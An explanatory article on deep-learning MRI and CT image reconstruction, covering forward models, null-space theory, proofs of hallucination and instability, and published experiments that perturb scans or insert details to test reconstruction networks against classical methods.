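# Deep-learning MRI and CT reconstruction: failures that phantoms and curated data did not show, and the parallel in interpretability

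## How MRI and CT images are computed and how the methods are tested

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT) produce cross-sectional images of the inside of the body. The scanners record indirect measurements, and a computer then calculates the image from them, a step called image reconstruction. Over the past decade researchers have trained neural networks to do part of this calculation, so that MRI scans can be shorter and CT scans can use less radiation. On the usual tests these networks beat the older methods by a wide margin. But a network can score well even when its image omits a small lesion, because the scores average the error over the whole image and the lesion may fill only a few dozen pixels. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by studying the numbers inside it, has a similar difficulty because its methods also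 turn data that people cannot read directly into something they can.

### What the scanners measure

An MRI scanner holds the body in a strong magnetic field, tips the magnetisation of its hydrogen nuclei with a radio pulse, and records the radio signal that comes back. Additional magnetic fields that vary with position make the phase of that signal depend on position. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) derives from this that each recorded sample is one value of the Fourier transform of the image. Each value measures how strongly the image contains a pattern of stripes with a particular spacing and direction. The grid of all these values is called k-space. Its centre holds the coarse patterns, which carry overall shape and contrast, and its outer parts hold the fine patterns, which carry sharp edges. The scanner collects k-space piece by piece, usually line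 by line, which takes time, and an examination can easily exceed 30 minutes, according to *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018).

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and measures how much of each beam arrives on the other side. *The LoDoPaB-CT Dataset* (Leuschner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) explains that if a beam starts with intensity I₀ and ends with intensity I₁, then by the Beer–Lambert law ln(I₀/I₁) equals the total attenuation along its path. These values, one for each angle and position of the beam, make up the sinogram, from which the CT image is computed.

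The same equation describes both machines:

y = Ax + n

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements, and n is noise. A is the forward operator, which maps an image to the measurements the scanner would record. In CT, A adds up attenuation along each ray. In MRI, A multiplies the image by the sensitivity of each receiver coil, takes the Fourier transform, and keeps only the samples the scanner collected. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, add that engineers often know A precisely, but only in part when the patient moves or the magnetic field is uneven.

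### Why less data makes the problem harder

To shorten an MRI scan, the scanner has to collect less of k-space. The acceleration factor R is the number of measurements in a full scan divided by the number collected, so R = 4 means a quarter of the data. Leaving out the outer parts of k-space blurs the image. Skipping lines in between makes shifted copies of the body overlap, an artefact called aliasing. Several receiver coils make up for part of the loss, since each is most sensitive to a different region. In theory a scanner with 15 coils could run 15 times faster. Noise limits this technique, called parallel imaging, to a factor of two or three in the clinic, according to Zbontar and colleagues. Once y has fewer independent entries than x, infinitely many images fit the same measurements. These images differ by elements of the null space of A, which are the image changes that leave the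 measurements unchanged.

*Conditional Normalizing Flows for Low-Dose Computed Tomography Image Reconstruction* (2020) describes two ways to cut the dose of a CT scan, which are to measure from fewer angles or to weaken the beam. Too few angles leave streaks across the image. A weaker beam makes the measurements noisier, and the inversion amplifies even small errors in them. For their simulated low-dose scans, Leuschner and colleagues chose 4,096 photons per detector pixel before attenuation, and an attenuation of 20 per metre for water. With these values, a ray that crosses 26 cm of water delivers 4,096 × e^(−5.2) photons on average, or about 23. Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so this count varies by about 5, or a fifth. With half the beam, the variation is about 30%.

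### From inversion formulas to unrolled networks

When the data are complete and the noise is low, a formula is enough to compute the image. In MRI the formula is the inverse Fourier transform, which the computer applies to each coil's data before combining the coil images. In CT it is filtered back projection, in which the computer sharpens each projection with a filter, smears it back across the image along the rays that produced it, and adds up the smears from all angles. *Rotational Augmented Noise2Inverse for Low-dose Computed Tomography Reconstruction* (2023) writes this as AᵀF, where F is the filter and Aᵀ the smearing, and treats it as an approximate inverse of A for data without noise. Both formulas are fast, but they contain no assumptions about what bodies look like, so they cannot make up for data that the scanner did not collect.

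Iterative methods add such an assumption. They search for the image x that minimises

½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The term ½‖Ax − y‖² measures the mismatch between the real measurements and those that x would have produced. Engineers call a small mismatch data consistency. The regulariser R(x), which is unrelated to the acceleration factor R, penalises images that look wrong, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Heckel and colleagues interpret R(x) probabilistically, as a measure of how improbable an image was before the scan.

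Compressed sensing, the best-known of these methods, uses a hand-designed regulariser. A common choice is the sum of the absolute wavelet coefficients of the image. Another, total variation, adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Either sum is small when the image is sparse, meaning a few non-zero numbers describe it well. The computer starts from a rough image and alternates between bringing Ax closer to y and shrinking the small coefficients to zero. This works well when the gaps in k-space are random, because the aliasing then looks like noise and the shrinking removes it.

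A neural network replaces R(x), the hand-written idea of a good image, with one learned from examples. In the simplest design, the computer first makes a quick image by direct inversion, filling in missing k-space samples with zeros in MRI or using filtered back projection in CT, and a network then cleans it. The network is often a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages to capture large structures and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Researchers train it on pairs of degraded and complete images until its outputs are close to the complete ones. Such a network runs quickly, but no later step compares the cleaned image with y, which Çukur and colleagues give as one reason purely data-driven networks can lose accuracy.

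Unrolled networks put the comparison back. They copy a fixed number of rounds of an iterative method, and in the version that Heckel and colleagues trace to the variational network of Hammernik and colleagues, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₜAᴴ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ)

Axₜ is the scan that the current image would have produced. Subtracting y leaves the discrepancy, multiplying by Aᴴ (the conjugate transpose of A) converts that discrepancy into a correction to the image, and ηₜ sets the size of the correction. CNNₜ is a small convolutional network that removes noise and aliasing. It replaces the term that ordinary gradient descent would compute from the regulariser. Training adjusts all the rounds together. Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026) test versions with 4, 8 and 12 rounds in *MosaicMRI*.

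Researchers train generative models, such as diffusion models, on complete images and use A and y only when they reconstruct a scan.

### The usual test

A shortened scan provides no complete image against which to check a reconstruction. Researchers therefore take a complete scan, delete part of its data, reconstruct an image from the rest, and compare it with the image from the complete data. This is called retrospective undersampling. In the protocol of Zbontar and colleagues, a mask for R = 4 keeps the central 8% of the k-space lines and enough of the others to reach a quarter of the total. For R = 8 it keeps the central 4%. The mask picks the remaining lines at random for knees and at even spacing for brains. An advantage of this design is that both images come from the same scan, so the patient cannot have moved between them. However, deleting lines on a computer does not reproduce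 what happens when a scanner runs faster. Zbontar and colleagues list spin relaxation, eddy currents and field distortions among the effects that their masks leave out, and they describe the step from this test to the clinic as an open problem.

CT studies often simulate even more of their data. Leuschner and colleagues had no raw projections for their chest scans, so they treated the finished images as the truth, computed projections from 1,000 angles and added photon noise. They computed the projections on a finer grid (1,000 × 1,000 pixels) than that of the reference images (362 × 362) to avoid an "inverse crime", in which the same discrete model generates the data and reconstructs the image, which makes the problem artificially easy.

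The people who assemble such data also exclude some scans. Leuschner and colleagues removed patients whose scans were too noisy to serve as a reference, along with some scans of unsuitable geometry, and kept 812 of about 1,010 patients. Arguello and colleagues checked their MRI scans and removed those with severe motion or strong magnetic field distortions. This is sensible if the aim is a clean reference, but it keeps some of the most difficult scans out of the test.

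Even a complete scan of a patient provides only another reconstruction to compare against. A phantom avoids this problem because it is a manufactured object whose composition physicists know before they scan it. They can check whether a disc of known size and contrast appears in the image, and how sharp its edge is. Çukur and colleagues place phantoms at the first stage of development, before retrospective patient data and clinical trials. Phantoms can also be digital, such as the Shepp–Logan phantom, a set of ellipses that imitates a slice through a head.

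### The scores

Three scores dominate the comparison between a reconstruction x̂ and its reference x. The normalised root-mean-square error is

NRMSE = ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖

and lower is better. Zbontar and colleagues report its square, NMSE. Other authors divide by the brightness range of the reference, so an NRMSE means little without its convention. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( max(x)² / MSE ), with MSE = ‖x̂ − x‖² / n

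for an image of n pixels. Higher is better, and a gain of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold smaller mean squared error. The structural similarity index compares small patches u of the reconstruction and v of the reference:

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / [ (μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂) ]

Here μ is the mean brightness of a patch, σ² is its variance, σᵤᵥ is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by a number close to zero. The computer slides a window, usually 7 × 7 pixels, over the image and averages the results, which gives 1 for a perfect match.

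Learned methods score much higher than classical ones on these measures. On the simulated chest scans of Leuschner and colleagues, filtered back projection reached 24.4 dB and an SSIM of 0.426, while a U-Net that cleaned up its output reached 34.2 dB and 0.820. On MRI scans of joints and spines at R = 4, Arguello and colleagues measured 41.6 dB and 0.946 for an unrolled network, against 32.3 dB and 0.627 for ESPIRiT, a classical method that uses several coils.

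PSNR and SSIM do not always agree. When Zbontar and colleagues ran total variation on fat-suppressed knee scans at R = 8, PSNR was highest at λ = 0.1 and SSIM at λ = 0.0001, a thousand times weaker. The stronger setting gives smoother images without the fine texture of the reference. Arguello and colleagues also tested a generative method without a data-consistency step. Its PSNR was close to that of ESPIRiT and its SSIM, about 0.84, was far higher, but its images contained hallucinations, which are plausible structures that the object does not have. These structures did not fit the measurements. They suspect that the missing step is a cause, along with a general trade-off between realistic appearance and low error. The missing step probably does not explain everything, since a U-Net that also lacked it came within about 1 dB of the unrolled network at R = 8. Data consistency also does not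 guarantee a faithful image. Çukur and colleagues reconstructed a brain scan in several ways, and the unrolled network trained on many patients suppressed artefacts best but still added "a few subtle synthetic features".

A small lesion has little effect on these averages. For example, a knee image might have 320 × 320 pixels, each 0.5 mm wide, and contain a lesion of 5 × 5 pixels that differs from its surroundings by 20% of the maximum brightness. A reconstruction that erases the lesion but is otherwise perfect has a PSNR of 50 dB, better than any average above. If ordinary errors have already reduced the PSNR to 40 dB, erasing the lesion lowers it by about 0.4 dB. By comparison, the unrolled network's scores in the MosaicMRI test had a standard deviation of 4.25 dB between scans. For SSIM, only about one window in 800 overlaps the lesion. When Zbontar and colleagues recommended these scores,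 they wrote that global metrics do not necessarily capture the detail that matters, and that the real test would be whether radiologists reach the same diagnosis from the full and the accelerated scan.

### Raw data and fastMRI

Much of this research relies on fastMRI, a dataset that NYU Langone Health and Facebook AI Research released in 2018 with raw k-space data from knees and expanded a year later to include brains. Zbontar and colleagues count 8,344 raw volumes (167,375 slices) and finished images from another 20,000 examinations. A public leaderboard scores submissions against references that the organisers do not release, and the dataset also became the basis of a competition, the fastMRI challenge. Outside medicine, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) uses the knee scans for one of the tasks on which it compares general methods of training neural networks.

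Raw data are scarce because hospitals have little use for them. The scanner usually discards the k-space data once it has computed the image, and the hospital keeps the image in DICOM, the standard radiology file format. Complete scans are even rarer because clinics seldom have time for them, and they may be impossible for a moving organ such as the heart. Even in fastMRI, most of the finished images came from accelerated scans.

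Finished images, by contrast, are plentiful, because other researchers need them to outline tumours or look for signs of disease. Zbontar and colleagues found no k-space data in any of the most prominent public MRI collections of 2018. The situation has improved only slightly since. Arguello and colleagues list twelve earlier public collections of raw MRI data, nine of which hold 312 scans or fewer, and their own collection adds 3,150 scans. Leuschner and colleagues note that CT data sets rarely include the projections, so they had to simulate theirs.

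*Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers without raw data download finished images, apply a forward Fourier transform, and treat the result as if it were the k-space of a complete scan. The scanner's software or the database may already have enlarged, filtered or compressed those images, often without recording this in the files.

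## What missing measurements allow: invented detail, lost detail and instability

When a scanner skips part of k-space, the reconstruction method has to fill the gap from its assumptions about what bodies look like. Linear algebra separates what the scanner measured from what the method supplied. Any reconstruction x̂ is the sum of two images:

x̂ = A⁺Ax̂ + (I − A⁺A)x̂

Here I is the identity, which leaves an image unchanged, and A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the forward operator A. A⁺ returns the image with the smallest norm among those that best fit the measurements. In single-coil MRI, this is the quick image made by filling the gaps in k-space with zeros. A⁺Ax̂ is the measured part of the reconstruction x̂, and (I − A⁺A)x̂ is its null-space part.

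The pseudoinverse satisfies AA⁺A = A, so

A(I − A⁺A)x̂ = Ax̂ − AA⁺Ax̂ = 0

The null-space part of x̂ adds exactly zero to Ax̂, so a data-consistency check gives the same result whether that part contains a real lesion, a false one or nothing. The correction steps inside an unrolled network have the same limit, because the term Aᴴ(Axₜ − y) is always perpendicular to the null space and can correct only the measured part. If the network starts from the zero-filled image, the null-space part of its output comes entirely from the trained layers.

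The part of the image that the scan does not measure, called the null space or kernel, is large. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an MRI image of 256 × 256 pixels, which has 65,536 unknowns. A single-coil scan that keeps a quarter of k-space supplies 16,384 numbers, so the null space has 49,152 dimensions.

### A signal of four pixels

A row of four pixels, which has four Fourier coefficients, is enough to show the effect. Coefficient 0 is the sum of the pixels. Coefficient 2 alternately adds and subtracts them, so it responds to stripes one pixel wide. Suppose the scanner measures coefficients 0, 1 and 3 and skips coefficient 2.

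| Signal | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 (not measured) | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 3, 1) | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The flat signal and the striped signal give identical measurements. They differ by (1, −1, 1, −1), and the null space consists of the multiples of this pattern. A network trained only on flat signals returns (2, 2, 2, 2) for both. This erases the stripe from the striped object, yet the residual Ax̂ − y is exactly zero. A network trained only on striped signals returns a stripe for the flat object, also with zero residual. If both signals are equally common in the training set and training minimises squared error, the best output is their average, (2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5). This is a faint stripe that matches neither object, and its residual is also zero.

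Extra knowledge rules out some signals but still leaves more than one possibility. Every signal of the form (2 + c, 2 − c, 2 + c, 2 − c) fits the measurements, and the rule that brightness cannot be negative only restricts c to the range from −2 to 2.

A network can still get the null-space part right. Coarse and fine patterns go together in real anatomy, so learned methods can often infer much of the null-space part from the measured part. Null-space errors of this kind can arise only when two images that could both occur in patients differ mainly in the null space, such as images of a knee with and without a small tear.

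### From accuracy to instability

A scanner often records the critical information faintly instead of missing it altogether. With several receiver coils, for example, the combined data contain many of the skipped patterns, but some are so weak that noise can hide them. We can imitate this by measuring coefficient 2 with a gain of 0.01. The flat signal then gives 0 and the striped signal gives 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The measurements differ by only 0.04, although the images differ by ‖(1, −1, 1, −1)‖ = 2.

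Now take any reconstruction method Ψ that recovers two images x and x′ to within an error η, and let their measurements differ by ε. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − Ψ(Ax)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖ ≤ 2η + ‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖

Rearranging and dividing by ε gives the factor by which the method amplifies the difference between the two measurements:

‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ / ε ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / ε

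In the example, a method that recovers both signals exactly has an amplification of at least 2/0.04 = 50. An error of 0.04 in one measurement is enough to change its output from the flat signal to the striped one. A method with an error of η = 0.5 on each signal still has an amplification of at least 25. At η = 1 the bound drops to zero, and a method that always returns the average of the two signals achieves this, since the average is at distance 1 from both. The bound does not depend on the method being a neural network, so it also applies to a formula written by hand.

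Gottschling and colleagues prove a stronger version for a linear A and a continuous method. If the method recovers two images, x and x′, each with an error below η, and their measurements differ by at most η, then the method is at least as unstable as the bound requires throughout a ball around the measurements of x. Under mild conditions on the metric, some perturbation of the measurements no larger than η makes the method add a false detail at least as large as x − x′, and another makes it remove a real detail of that size. The instability result holds for any metric, so replacing squared error with a score closer to human vision does not avoid it. Training is meant to make the errors small, so one suitable pair of images in the training set is enough to meet the conditions.

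They illustrate the theorem by adding an artificial tumour of norm 0.4 to an image. The sampling pattern takes mainly low frequencies, and the tumour changes the measurements by only 0.0056, so a method that recovered both images exactly would have to amplify differences in the measurements by a factor of about 72. The team trained a network on the two images and then found small perturbations that made the tumour appear in the healthy image and disappear from the other. Sparse regularisation (compressed sensing) was stable on the same data but did not recover the tumour at all, because the tumour lies so close to the null space.

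The theorem also explains why several obvious remedies do not work:

- Enforcing data consistency changes nothing, because a method that recovers both images exactly is already consistent with both sets of measurements.
- Training with many sampling patterns does not shrink the null space of the one pattern that a given patient's scan uses.
- More training images can only add further pairs that look alike to the scanner.
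- Adding random noise to a harmful perturbation usually leaves it harmful, because the perturbations around it are harmful as well.

Adversarial training, in which the network also trains on the worst small perturbations of each example, can make a network stable but inaccurate. *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) shows that if two training images have the same measurements, the best network under this kind of training returns their average, so its error on each is half the distance between them.

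### Limits that hold for every method

In the four-pixel example, the average has a worst error of 1, and no method can do better on these two signals when coefficient 2 is missing. Gottschling and colleagues call a method optimal if its worst error over all the images of interest is as small as possible. They prove that for some sets of images, every method that fits the training examples closely is worse than optimal. In the four-pixel example, if the training set contains only the flat signal but patients can have either, a network that reproduces the training example has a worst error of 2, twice that of the average. More training on that set would not reduce the error, and a test set of only flat signals would not reveal it.

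Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, extend the theory to noisy measurements and to forward operators that may be nonlinear. They assume that the possible images form a bounded set and that the noise is additive and smaller than a known size. For each measurement, they define a feasible set of all the possible images that could have produced it with the permitted noise. The set's diameter is the largest distance between two of its images. They say a method hallucinates if its output is close to a different possible image and far from the true one. This definition also covers erased detail, because the two images may differ by a missing lesion as well as by an added one.

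They first prove that a method consistent with the data to within the noise can hallucinate only details whose effect on the measurements is at most twice the noise limit. In the four-pixel example with the weak measurement, the stripe contributes 0.04, so a consistent method can confuse the two signals only if the noise can reach about 0.02. Such a method cannot hallucinate a detail with a larger effect on the measurements, provided the forward operator is right.

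Below that limit, a method will hallucinate for some image in every feasible set with more than one member if it returns only possible images, stays consistent with the data, and gives one answer or a narrow cluster of answers. With noise just above 0.02, both the flat and the striped signal can produce a reading of 0.02 for coefficient 2, so a method that returns only one of them is wrong whenever the object was the other. The result also applies to total variation and diffusion models. It doesn't cover a method that returns several widely different images, but a radiologist then has to decide what to do with them. The other remedy is to change the scan to shrink the feasible sets.

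The size of a feasible set in patients is hard to determine. Iagaru and colleagues estimate it by searching a collection of images for those that fit the same measurement, and use the estimates in software that assesses doubtful details. The estimate approaches the true diameter from below, because adding images to the collection can widen the set but not narrow it. A small estimate may mean that the scan leaves little room for error, or that the collection contains too few unusual patients.

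### Accurate networks that no algorithm can compute

A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so where a stable solution exists, a stable and accurate network exists too. Colbrook and colleagues prove that in some cases no training algorithm can find one. In their theorem, the network's target is the image that minimises a sparse-regularisation objective like the one in compressed sensing. The algorithm can access A, the measurements and the solutions to any finite precision, but never exactly.

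For every whole number K above 2, there is a class of well-conditioned problems for which no algorithm can produce a network accurate to K digits, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above one half. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but there is no upper limit on the number of training examples it needs. For K − 2 digits, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough.

An example with two unknowns is minimising |u| + |v| subject to u + av = 1. If a is slightly below 1, the solution is (1, 0), and if a is slightly above 1, it is very nearly (0, 1). An algorithm that receives a as 1.000… has to stop reading digits and give an answer while the true a may still be on either side of 1. The two solutions are about 1.41 apart, so the answer is wrong by about 0.7 or more in one of the cases. Colbrook and colleagues also tested two kinds of network on problems with 20 unknowns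 and 19 measurements. When the required error was 0.001 (K = 3), the errors were 0.0030 and 0.0026, and they did not improve when the inputs became about a million times more precise.

These results have less to do with lost lesions than the null-space theorems do. A barrier at the sixth digit would not matter to a radiologist, and the theorem does not show which class MRI or CT belongs to. It also concerns distance to the minimiser of an objective, and that minimiser may differ from the patient's anatomy. The theorem does refute the argument that, because a good network exists, enough data and computing power will find it.

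### What the theorems leave open about frequency

None of these theorems shows how often reconstruction fails in practice. Gottschling and colleagues come closest by showing that random noise has a nonzero probability of producing a harmful perturbation. That probability may be tiny, because a noise vector with thousands of components almost never falls into a particular small ball. Under stronger assumptions they derive a minimum size for the ball, but they do not calculate a failure rate for any scanner or network. They add that patient movement and differences in anatomy are harder to model than noise, which is one reason to want worst-case guarantees. Iagaru and colleagues cite later theorems showing that methods that are too accurate on particular images hallucinate "with high probability", but this result depends on having such images, and nobody has counted how many patients' scans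 qualify.

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) searched for harmful perturbations of existing networks. They allow that large statistical tests might show the resulting artefacts to be infrequent. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a review of 263 studies, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) similarly write that the mathematics shows that a small local error can escape the usual scores, "not that it commonly does". To get a rate from the theorems, researchers would have to know how often two plausible anatomies share nearly the same measurements and how often the method picks the wrong one, which only patient data can show.

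### Stable regularisers and their cost

Despite the impossibility results, a method can be both stable and accurate if the images of interest stay away from the null space. Suppose that a four-pixel signal has at most one bright pixel and that coefficient 2 is again missing. Two such signals differ in at most two pixels, whereas every non-zero pattern in the null space involves all four, so two different signals can never give the same measurements. The distance between the signals is at most 0.71 times the distance between their measurements, so the problem does not force a method to amplify measurement errors. If two pixels can be bright, different signals can give the same measurements, as (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) do.

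Compressed sensing relies on a general form of this condition, the robust null space property. If A has the property, the reconstruction error is at most a constant times the noise plus a term that grows as the image becomes less sparse. Colbrook and colleagues build networks with this guarantee, called FIRENETs (fast iterative restarted networks). For Fourier sampling with a suitable random pattern, the number of measurements must be roughly proportional to the number of significant wavelet coefficients in the image, times a logarithmic factor. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. The algorithm computes a FIRENET's weights from A and the sparsity settings, not from a collection of patient images, so a FIRENET is a neural network mainly in form. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) accepts FIRENET as a good example of a stable and accurate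 network but describes training a network to be both as difficult.

A regulariser learned from images can also allow a stability analysis. In *Total Deep Variation*, Kobler, Effland and colleagues (2020) use a convolutional network as R(x). Reconstruction reduces the data mismatch plus R(x) by gradient descent and stops after a time also learned in training. Because the network uses smooth functions, the team can bound how much the result changes when the starting image or the learned parameters change. The bounds depend on the regulariser's local Lipschitz constant, a measure of its steepness, which they estimate numerically. They report robustness to adversarial perturbations and state-of-the-art results on several restoration and medical reconstruction tasks.

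The instability bound also limits how accurate a stable method can be. If a method amplifies differences between measurements by at most a factor of L, its errors on the flat and striped signals with the weak measurement must add up to at least 2 − 0.04L. For L = 50, both errors can be zero. For L = 5, they add up to at least 1.8, when the signals themselves are only 2 apart. A simple quadratic penalty on stripes with L = 5 returns the flat signal correctly and the striped one with a tenth of its stripe. A learned regulariser with the same amplification can divide the error differently but cannot reduce the total. Training for a low average error will put most of the error on the rarer signal, and lesions are rarer than healthy tissue.

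Gottschling and colleagues describe cases in which a learned method achieves lower errors than sparse regularisation only by becoming unstable, and the larger the gain, the greater the instability. Colbrook and colleagues show that a network can instead lose detail to gain stability. They trained two U-nets on images of ellipses to reconstruct from 15% of the Fourier coefficients. The U-net trained without noise reproduced a small piece of inserted text but was unstable, while the one trained with noise was stable but erased the text almost entirely. A FIRENET kept the text and was stable. Its guarantee covers images that are nearly sparse in wavelets and scans that sample them adequately, and Gottschling's artificial tumour shows that a lesion can fall outside those conditions.

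## Experiments that perturb the scan or insert a detail

The instability theorems prove that harmful perturbations exist, but they do not identify one for an existing network. To find one, researchers search with the same gradient calculations used in training. Antun and colleagues did this in 2020 for published MRI and CT networks and added two tests that need no search. They concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods. Other groups then ran similar searches against classical methods and disputed that networks are less stable.

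### Three tests on six networks

The perturbation search starts from an image x and its measurements y = Ax. The computer looks for a small change r to the image that makes

‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

as large as possible, where f is the network. A large r would change the output of any method, so the search also has to keep r small. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, describe the approach as, in essence, maximising

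½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

where λ sets the penalty on the size of r. At each step the computer works out how the output would respond to a change in each component of r, moves r slightly in the direction that increases the total, and repeats. If the team stops the search early, the perturbation is smaller, so they could produce a series of perturbations of increasing strength for the same image.

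To test inserted details, Antun and colleagues drew playing-card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT" onto an image, computed the measurements from it, and checked whether the marks survived reconstruction. The marks are easy to see in the original, as a small tumour might be. They argue that a network that loses the marks will probably lose other details of the same size.

The extra-data test gives a network more k-space or sinogram data per scan than it had in training and checks whether its images improve, as they do with classical methods. Some Philips MRI scanners let the operator choose the undersampling for every scan, so a network trained on 25% of k-space might receive 35%.

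As a control, the team ran a compressed-sensing method on the same measurements. If the control had also failed, the problem might have been in the measurements rather than the network. The team did not set out to compare image quality, and on unperturbed images the network sometimes did better and the control sometimes did.

The six networks differ in design, training images and amount of data. A dash in the table means that the main article shows no result for that combination.

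| Network | Scan and training images | Data sampled | Perturbation search | Inserted detail | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Low-resolution single-coil MRI; brains, with white noise added to the k-space data | 60% | Unstable; an inserted heart symbol vanishes | Kept | The network accepts only one sampling rate |
| DAGAN | Medium-resolution single-coil MRI; brains | 20% | – | Strongly blurred | Worse |
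| Deep MRI | Medium-resolution single-coil MRI; hearts | 33% | Unstable; false structure that is hard to recognise | Kept | Better |
| Ell 50 | CT; images of ellipses only | 50 lines of the sinogram | – | Lost completely | Much worse |
| Med 50 | CT; patient images from the Mayo Clinic | 50 lines of the sinogram | Moderately unstable, with severe artefacts | – | Worse, but less steeply than Ell 50 |
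| MRI-VN | 15-coil MRI; knees | 15% | Unstable; misleading artefacts | Moderately degraded | No improvement |

Deep MRI failed the perturbation search and passed the other two tests. The largest of three perturbations distorted its reconstruction so badly that a clinician would reject it, but had no visible effect on the control. The smallest was invisible and arguably more dangerous, because the resulting image was wrong but still looked physically possible. The network reproduced the inserted letters and symbols, although its training set had contained none of them and the team had cut the data from 33% to 25%.

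The team tested AUTOMAP by adding a heart symbol to a brain image and perturbing the measurements in four steps of increasing size. The heart faded and finally disappeared from the reconstruction. Both the perturbations and the damage to the image looked like white noise. Since noise of this kind is common in MRI, a radiologist would have little reason to distrust the image.

The perturbations that caused artefacts in AUTOMAP's images were completely different from those that caused them in Deep MRI's, and so were the artefacts. A radiologist who has learned to recognise one network's typical errors therefore cannot rely on that knowledge with another.

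Antun and colleagues also observe that networks that are very stable in one of the first two tests tend to be very unstable in the other. AUTOMAP and Deep MRI follow this pattern, while MRI-VN had trouble with both tests. The pattern is consistent with the theoretical trade-off between accuracy and stability.

The inserted-detail and extra-data tests are closer to hospital practice than the perturbation search, since a patient may have a lesion unlike any in the training set and an operator may change the scan settings. But the failures in these tests are also easier to explain. Ell 50 had trained only on ellipses, so the team was not entirely surprised that it could not reproduce letters. The remedy for the extra-data failures is to train a separate network for every sampling rate and pattern, although Antun and colleagues estimate that this could take hundreds of networks.

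### Searching for the worst case of a classical method

In the perturbation search, compressed sensing, the control, was tested only on the perturbation that the computer had found for the network. That perturbation did it little harm, but compressed sensing may have a worst case of its own. Darestani and colleagues argue that a fair comparison needs a separate search for each method.

Such a search is harder for classical methods. Standard software can calculate how a neural network's output changes with its input, because the network is a chain of simple operations. Total variation and compressed sensing instead return the image that minimises an objective, so there is no such chain to differentiate. According to Darestani and colleagues, Genzel, Macdonald and März solved this in 2020 by writing the iterations of total-variation minimisation as the layers of a network. They then ran the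 same kind of search against total variation and against learned methods, including a U-Net, and found "superior robustness of the learned reconstruction schemes", the opposite of what Antun and colleagues had concluded.

Darestani and colleagues compared four methods on multi-coil fastMRI scans at R = 4. Two were trained networks, a U-Net and the end-to-end variational network (VarNet), which is an unrolled network that also estimates the coil sensitivities. The third was compressed sensing with wavelets. The fourth, ConvDecoder, is a neural network that uses no training set. For each scan, an optimizer adjusts its weights from random starting values until its output image fits the measurements. The only assumptions about anatomy come from the network's structure, which produces smooth images more easily than noisy ones.

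They put a fixed limit on the perturbation z, which they added to the measurements:

‖z‖ ≤ ε‖y‖

with ε up to 0.08, or 8% of the size of the data. For the two trained networks, the computer took gradient steps and scaled z back whenever it exceeded the limit. For compressed sensing and ConvDecoder, they combined the reconstruction and the search in one calculation. For compressed sensing, the computer minimised

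½‖Ax − (y + z)‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁ − β‖x − x*‖²

over the image x and the perturbation z together. Here H is the wavelet transform and x* the true image. The first two terms are the usual objective of compressed sensing for the perturbed data, and the last term rewards images far from the truth. The team then discarded x and ran ordinary compressed sensing on y + z, to check that the perturbation also damaged the normal method.

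They did this for ten knee images and applied every perturbation to all four methods. Each method lost quality under the perturbation made for it, and compressed sensing was damaged considerably. Perturbations made for the U-Net had a relatively mild effect on compressed sensing, and those made for compressed sensing did little damage to the U-Net. Replacing wavelets with two other sparse representations made no real difference. The control results of Antun and colleagues can therefore be correct without showing that compressed sensing is more robust.

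The curves of Darestani and colleagues seem to put ConvDecoder slightly ahead of the U-Net and compressed sensing, with VarNet last, but the team rejects this ranking. The search can get stuck at a perturbation that is bad but not the worst, so a method may look robust only because the search did poorly on it. The same problem affects the other comparisons. Such a search can prove that a harmful perturbation exists, but failing to find one proves very little.

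The result does not contradict the proofs that compressed sensing is stable, because the constant in their error bound may be well above 1. With a constant of 3, for example, a perturbation of 8% could cause an error of 24%. Darestani and colleagues also used masks that keep whole lines of k-space, and it is unclear whether the proofs' conditions hold for such masks and real knees. Under known conditions, the proofs rule out extreme amplification, which nobody can do for a typical trained network, but they do not ensure that a perturbation of a few per cent causes little damage.

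### Different scans and small features

Darestani and colleagues also tested the same methods on unperturbed scans that differed from the training scans. Classical methods depend on earlier data too, through the choice of settings such as λ, so the team tuned those settings on the networks' training scans.

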